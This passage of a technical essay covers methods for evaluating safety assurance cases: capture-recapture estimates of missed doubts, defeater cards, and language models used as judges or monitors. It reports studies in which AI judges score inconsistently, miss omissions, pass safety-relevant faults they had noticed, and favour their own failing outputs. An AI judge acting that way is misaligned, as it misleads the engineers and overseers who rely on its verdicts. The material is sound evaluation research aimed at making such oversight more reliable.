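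Capture-recapture, the method behind the estimate of how many fallacies the European airspace case contains, can also estimate the total number of doubts. If two reviewers search independently and find n1 and n2 doubts, with m in common, the total is about

N = n1 × n2 / m.

For the fallacies in the airspace case, that is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

Bloomfield tried this by having ChatGPT and Gemini propose doubts about a project called Hardens. Together, the models found about 40 different doubts, and the formula gave an estimated total of about 70. Two lists of 24 doubts with 8 in common would give roughly these numbers. Bloomfield called the result "not meaningful" but thought it hinted at a possible approach.

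One difficulty is deciding which doubts are the same. One doubt from ChatGPT was that too much abstraction in model checking, an automated way of verifying a design, could hide real defects. One from Gemini was that a particular model of the system left out timing and hardware failures. Bloomfield classed Gemini's doubt as a specific version of ChatGPT's. If a scorer matched doubts more leniently and m rose from 8 to 12, the estimate would fall from 72 to 48.

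The more serious problem is that the models aren't independent, since they learned from much of the same text. Suppose a system has 100 doubts. Half are generic, such as "Unless the tests miss some inputs", and half depend on details of this particular machine. Each model finds 80% of the generic doubts and 10% of the specific ones. Each list then has 45 doubts, with about 32.5 in common on average, and the formula gives

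45 × 45 / 32.5 = 62.

The two models have found about 58 different doubts between them. This is 58% of the total, but they appear to have found over 90%. Nearly all the doubts they missed are specific to the machine.

More generally, let a and b be the average chances that each model finds a doubt, and let C be the covariance of those chances across doubts. C is positive if doubts that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. For a long list, the estimate is about

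N × ab / (ab + C),

which is too low whenever C is positive. In the example, ab is 0.2025 and C is 0.1225.

Pairing a person with a model should help, but only partly, because some doubts are obvious to both. In the user study that Viger described, about 23% of the doubts came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of all the distinct doubts found, the other 47% came from both. For every 100 doubts found, the formula gives 70 × 77 / 47, or about 115 in total. That would mean eight practitioners and a 2024 model missed only 13% of all the doubts about their systems, which is hard to believe.

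The formula can also overestimate the total. The engineers who wrote the collider case each took a different subsystem, so their lists would have had little in common and the formula would have produced an enormous total. When reviewers search the same material, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. They have good reason to keep looking if the estimate is far above the number of doubts found, but a small gap doesn't show that few doubts remain.

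Problems that occur after a system is deployed provide a list of doubts that doesn't depend on what the case's author or reviewers thought to include. Researchers could take a system that has been in service for ten years, have a model write a case from the original design documents, and count how many of the later problems the case addressed. This list would also be incomplete, and the model might know about famous accidents from its training data.

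### Which doubts matter most

Bloomfield noted that the two models didn't generate the doubt he considered most important, although they generated others of the same class. In a simple count, this is one miss among 70.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt, with sections on what, why, who, when, where and how. The "why" section covers severity (how badly the doubt damages the reasoning), impact (the consequences) and likelihood (whether the concern is theoretical or probable), which a count leaves out. Gohar and colleagues also found several doubts in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work," and the form should discourage such empty entries.

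One sample card concerns a drone that must detect and avoid nearby aircraft. In glare or partial cloud, its sensors can disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card's rating for this problem is moderate to high because evasive manoeuvres came late in two of eight test flights. The card also lists the problem's frequency as 15% of 100 test missions.

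The cards don't produce a score, but a researcher could use them to give each doubt a weight and calculate

weighted coverage = weight of the doubts answered / weight of all the doubts.

Suppose a case answers nine minor doubts, each with a weight of 1, but leaves a serious doubt with a weight of 20 unanswered. Its coverage is 90% by count and 31% (9/29) by weight. The weighted figure is a much better warning, but it depends on who chose the 20. For the drone, someone has to decide whether the likelihood is two in eight or 15 in 100. Reviewers who can't agree on whether a doubt is generic may also disagree about how serious it is.

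Authors can also manipulate the list of doubts. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and say that their cards don't eliminate the risk. An author who has answered 5 of 10 doubts can add 40 trivial ones, answer them all, and report 45 out of 50, or 90%. Sensible weights would prevent this, but they wouldn't help if the author left out the most serious doubt, because that raises both weighted and unweighted scores. Someone other than the author should therefore write the list. The cards also still need testing, because Gohar and colleagues worked through two examples in detail but left user studies for later.

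Even a fair percentage can mislead, because doubts don't reduce support for a claim in proportion to their number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* follows the stricter rule of Assurance 2.0, which treats a claim and every claim above it as unsupported while a doubt about that claim is unresolved. The team has to refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. A case that has dealt with 29 of 30 doubts (97%) may still be far from acceptable, since the last doubt might be that the timer sticks. A study that reports coverage should therefore also list the unanswered doubts, with the most serious first.

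## Using language models as judges

Counting the doubts a case answers still requires someone to decide what qualifies as an answer. Researchers have begun to give such decisions to model judges, which are language models that score or review assurance cases. Unlike a similarity score, a model judge's verdict can depend on what a claim means. A model can also review hundreds of cases in a day, which a panel of experts cannot. Few studies of assurance cases have tested whether the verdicts are right.

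### What the judge receives

Yu and colleagues wrote prompts with the usual parts. Each prompt explains GSN, supplies the case as structured prose, and defines one **criterion**. The model must give a score on a **scale** from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), with reasons for any score other than 1. Some versions add **rules** for working through the review. Under the rules for well-formedness, the model must list every identifier, mark the repeated ones, describe each structural problem and suggest a repair.

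A judge can also consult documents, such as test reports. Yu and colleagues supplied none because the documents behind their cases weren't public. Without them, a judge can assess whether "Testing results" is a sensible kind of evidence for the timer, but not whether the timer passed its tests.

### 960 reviews of four human-written cases

Yu and colleagues took their four criteria from the review process in the GSN standard.

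- Argument comprehension: does each piece of evidence connect to the main goal?
- Well-formedness: are there structural errors, such as loops or repeated identifiers?
- Expressive sufficiency: is every element clear and complete enough to understand?
- Argument criticism and defeat: are the premises enough for the conclusion, and what could defeat them?

The five human-written cases cover Baidu Apollo, the GPCA infusion pump, an instant messaging server, a lane management system and a highly automated car. Each has between 24 and 76 elements. One served as the worked example in some prompts, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed the other four. Each model reviewed each case on each criterion with three prompts, five times per prompt, for a total of 960 reviews.

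The models' average scores for the cases all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, with DeepSeek-R1 giving the lowest, but the models hardly agreed on individual scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1's lower scores explain some of the low agreement, because kappa counts even a small difference between scores as full disagreement.

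The infusion pump and messaging server cases both have known faults, including duplicate identifiers and unsupported goals, so they should score worse for well-formedness than a case without such faults. The published averages pool all four cases, so they don't show whether they did.

One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures. Informativeness is how concretely a review explains what is wrong, where and why. Coherence is freedom from invented or nonsensical statements, and usefulness is how much the review would help the developer of the assurance case. A second researcher had rated a sample to help set the guidelines, but the paper reports no agreement figure for that sample. The last three rows of the table show the published ratings averaged over the four models and four criteria.

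| | Basic prompt | With rules | With rules and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| Informativeness, all models | 3.19 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Coherence, all models | 2.56 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness, all models | 3.92 | 3.01 | 3.12 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews and that the prompt with rules and an example worked best. The table supports DeepSeek-R1's ranking, but adding the example made almost no difference overall. The example slightly helped two models, slightly hurt GPT-4o and had no effect on GPT-4.1.

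The rules made the reviews much more specific but only slightly reduced invented content. Informativeness rose by about 1.7 points and coherence by less than 0.3. The larger gain isn't surprising, because the rules require the model to name the element, describe the problem and suggest a repair, which is nearly the definition of informativeness.

The infusion pump case shows how a specific review can be wrong. It has two goals labelled G3, one about overinfusion, which has no support, and one about underinfusion, which has plenty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overinfusion goal lacked support. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported, in the same confident format, that both goals lacked support.

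In one review, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated identifiers in the assurance case. More often, the models found at least half of the duplicates but not all. A short program would find every duplicate every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for this. The models also missed some unsupported goals, sometimes ignored the format in their instructions, and gave generic advice when the prompt had no rules. When assessing expressive sufficiency, they often criticised a case's supporting documents as vague when they had not been given those documents.

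### A useful review can have the wrong verdict

None of the three ratings measures whether the judge's verdict is correct. Suppose a model reviews Gapped, the X-ray case without its timer branch, and writes that "Testing results" should name a particular report and say whether the machine passed. This advice is specific, true and helpful, so it would earn three good ratings, even though the review never mentions the missing timer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of model judges, makes the general point that their output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

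Measuring a judge's correctness requires a list of the real faults in each case, so that evaluators can count how many the judge finds, how many it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Yu and colleagues explain that no public reference reviews exist. But they knew where the duplicate identifiers and unsupported goals were, so they could have reported these counts for well-formedness.

The Apollo case, with its one-millimetre accuracy requirement, would be a good test of the harder criteria. The models reviewed it 240 times, but Yu and colleagues don't report whether any review questioned that requirement.

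### Checking claims against documents

A judge with access to the documents can check more than the wording. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to organise such checks for medical devices in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, but they haven't yet tested it.

In their framework, a language model attaches a record to every statement it generates, listing the source documents and their versions, the reasoning, the assumptions and any signs of weak support. In their example, a software change alters the timing of an infusion pump's blockage alarm. The model retrieves the alarm requirement, an earlier failure analysis, a test of the alarm's delay and a complaint about it. It then suggests that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough of the drug. An expert accepts, rejects or edits the suggestion, or merges it with an existing one, and records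 why.

Experts rate the support for a statement as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. The unsupported-claim rate is the share of statements that go beyond the evidence. For the X-ray goal "Timer interlock operating correctly", the rating might depend on what "Testing results" contains.

| What the invented test report describes | Support |
|---|---|
| The timer ended the exposure on time in every test, across all operating conditions | Direct |
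| The same result, but only at room temperature | Partial |
| Tests of the software alone | None |
| Two exposures that ran past the limit | Contradiction |

This check can catch faults that comparing wording can't, including a test that the machine failed. It should also catch Swapped, because the proof about the software doesn't support a claim about the timer.

It can't settle whether the inference is valid. Even if the documents directly support G2 and G3, a reviewer still has to decide whether

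G2 AND G3 IMPLIES G1.

No test report contains the answer. If a summary report states that the developers have eliminated all causes of overradiation, the check may even rate G1 as directly supported, because the report already contains that conclusion. In Gapped, the documents support the software goal as well as before. Gangopadhyay and colleagues accept that their checks cannot prove correctness and describe them as aids to expert review.

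False alarms are another problem. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added errors to medical answers and had a program split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each. In 380 pairs of original and altered answers where ordinary scoring had missed the error, the program flagged about 78% of the errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right, but an engineer would still have to check them all.

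### The Cyber Resilience Act cases

In their wildfire monitor study, Ikhwantri and colleagues tried several automatic checks on a real company's documents. The 307 references behind the study's traceability score of 86% came from 42 distinct source entries, of which only 22 had a file extension. Someone checking the others might first have to work out which file each one refers to.

The small model that judges whether one statement supports another reads only the descriptions in the generated case, not the documents. Its best accuracy on the auditor's records was 0.88. When that test included intermediate steps, a model trained on cases written from the company's documents scored 0.83, and one trained on text written without those documents scored 0.70, a difference of about four of the 30 pairs.

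The researchers also asked the company's product owner to examine 60 of the small models' verdicts. Half came from this model, which is based on BERT, and half from a small LLaMA model that was given examples only in its prompt. The product owner rated how well the highlighted words explained each verdict, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and judged whether the verdict was technically correct. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered the same questions. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

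| | BERT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner: verdict correct | 14 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Model judge: verdict correct | 5 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Product owner: average rating of explanations | 2.96 | 2.08 |
| Model judge: average rating of explanations | 3.27 | 3.21 |

The product owner clearly preferred BERT, while the model judge endorsed more of LLaMA's verdicts and rated the two models' explanations almost the same. Ikhwantri and colleagues included the model judge as a safeguard against bias because the product owner is one of the paper's authors. Its ratings don't support the product owner's, and there was no third rater to show which was right.

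The product owner's low agreement with BERT is also odd. If the 30 verdicts came from the test set, at least 22 of them matched the auditor's records, yet the product owner endorsed only 14. "Unsure" was a possible answer, so the product owner may not have thought the auditor was wrong. But the result does make 0.88 less reassuring, because that figure measures agreement with one set of records, and someone who knows the product well didn't give the same answers.

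### Testing a judge with planted faults

Comparing a judge with experts is the obvious test, but experts disagree and miss things. Planted faults provide a known answer. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and put one error into each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. This produced 416 faulty records, which six model judges reviewed separately from the originals. The main measure is

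D = P(flag | faulty) − P(flag | original).

A judge that flags everything catches every fault but has a D of 0.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. On faults that left the answer unchanged, D was necessarily about 0, because the judges saw the same text with and without the fault. With the full record, D rose to 0.75 and the judges flagged only 6% of the correct records. Including the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered D for misreported values by 0.18. This is a warning for assurance, because an assurance case is also its author's explanation of why everything is fine.

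Ghafouri also read 40 of the judges' "safe" verdicts on faulty records. In nine, the judge had identified a contradiction between a reported value and the hospital record but still gave a "safe" verdict. A test should therefore record the judge's reasons as well as its verdict.

Language model judges have more trouble detecting omissions than errors in the text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from some clinical notes and added or altered facts in others. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling a note with added or altered content from its intact version, where 0.5 is chance. For omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Rewording the question and taking votes made little difference. Judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so,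 the two versions of this method found only 25% and 37% of the flawed notes, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the intact ones.

A checklist has a related weakness, since it mostly catches the errors its author thought of. Farrow and colleagues found that an original answer and its damaged version often got the same score against clinicians' checklists. With an added criterion about invented evidence, the judge caught 91% of the inventions but also rejected real studies, especially ones published after its training data ended. A judge of assurance cases could likewise reject a genuine test report that is recent.

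Rule-based checkers and language-model judges work well together because they miss different faults. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority of the judges found 87%, and together they found 97%. Combining the six judges without the checker helped much less, raising D from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

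The proportion of faulty items also affects how far to trust a warning. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. A test set in which most items are faulty therefore makes a judge look more dependable than it would be on ordinary work.

All this evidence comes from medicine. No published study seems to have tested a model judge by planting faults in assurance cases. The closest equivalent to planted faults is the duplicate identifiers in Yu and colleagues' cases.

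### Repeats, order and wording

The same judge may give the same text different scores, and how often this happens varies by judge. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports 69% for a judge of tables. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs 94% of the time, although its agreement with a second judge was much lower. A judge can also be consistently wrong, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures self-consistency and agreement with people separately. Yu and colleagues ran every review five times but published averages rather than how often the five scores matched.

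Order matters most when a judge has to choose between two texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge. Random choice would reverse 50%. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) reports that the effect of a small change on a judge's similarity score depended on where in the document the change was. But all seven language models tested lowered their scores most for an added negation, which word counts and embeddings handle badly.

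Rewording the request also changes verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and subtracted the disagreement that each judge showed when given the same request again. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale, more than three times the next largest drop. Yu and colleagues also use an ordered scale, from 1 to 5, but no one seems to have tested how wording or order affects the review of assurance cases.

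### Judges that share the author's mistakes

A model may judge its own outputs too leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tests that a program could mark, so it was clear which outputs had failed. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts on code right, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

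When a language model judges its own wrong answers leniently, it could be favouring its own work, but a simpler explanation is that a model often can't recognise mistakes it has made. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a judge's leniency toward its own wrong answers with its leniency toward those of an equally capable model. Of 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither to any real extent.

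For someone who needs a reliable review, the fact that a judge missed a fault matters more than why it did. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Using a judge from a different model family is a better precaution, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges could also favour other models from their own family. In their tests, panels of judges from several families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

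Ikhwantri and colleagues used one Qwen model to write the cases and another as the judge. The judge rated explanations from BERT and LLaMA, so self-preference probably doesn't explain its disagreement with the product owner. The two Qwen models would be a bad pairing for judging the cases themselves.

It also helps to check whether the judge can do the task itself. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a programming bug that also appeared in its own attempts at the problem, of which only one in three succeeded. A cheaper judge solved the problem three times out of three and didn't make that mistake. For the X-ray machine, an evaluator could give the judge a description of the design and ask what could cause overradiation. If the judge's answer leaves out the timer, it probably won't notice when an assurance case does too.

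### A protocol for the X-ray cases

The variants of the X-ray case would make a small first test. Since the machine is invented, researchers would have to write a short design description and the four evidence documents. They would then have the judge review each variant separately.

| Version | What a correct review contains | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The gap about whether the intended dose is safe | The case |
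| Reworded | The same gap | The case |
| Branches in the other order | The same gap | The case |
| Swapped | Each goal cites documents about the other component | The four documents |
| Gapped | The timer is missing | The design description |

Because the original has a real gap, a judge that criticises it isn't necessarily raising a false alarm. The score should count only reviews that name the planted fault:

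D = P(names the fault | faulty version) − P(names the fault | original).

A review of Gapped counts as finding the flaw if it reports that the timer is missing. The same report about the original would be a false alarm. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors planted in scientific papers, uses a language model to decide whether an answer identifies the right error. With only five versions of one small case, a person can make most of these judgments.

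Each judge should review the five versions with and without the documents, using three wordings of the request and repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 300 reviews per judge. Two experts should independently review the same versions with the same documents. If the experts also miss the fault in Swapped, the documents may be unclear. For Gapped, half of the runs could use Fox and colleagues' method, which is to list everything in the design description that limits the dose and then look for each item in the case.

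Testing for self-preference requires generated text. Two models from different families could each reword Swapped without moving any evidence, and then judge both versions. Both versions would contain the same planted fault. If one model misses the fault more often in its own wording than in the other's, and the other model shows no such gap, the first may be favouring its own style.

The X-ray case has been public since 2016, which is a problem for Gapped in particular. A judge might report the missing timer because it memorized the original in training, not because it compared the case with the design. Researchers could reduce this risk by writing a new case about a different machine and planting the same kinds of fault. They will need several new cases anyway, because 300 reviews of one argument measure how consistent a judge is on that argument but give little evidence of how it would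 handle others.
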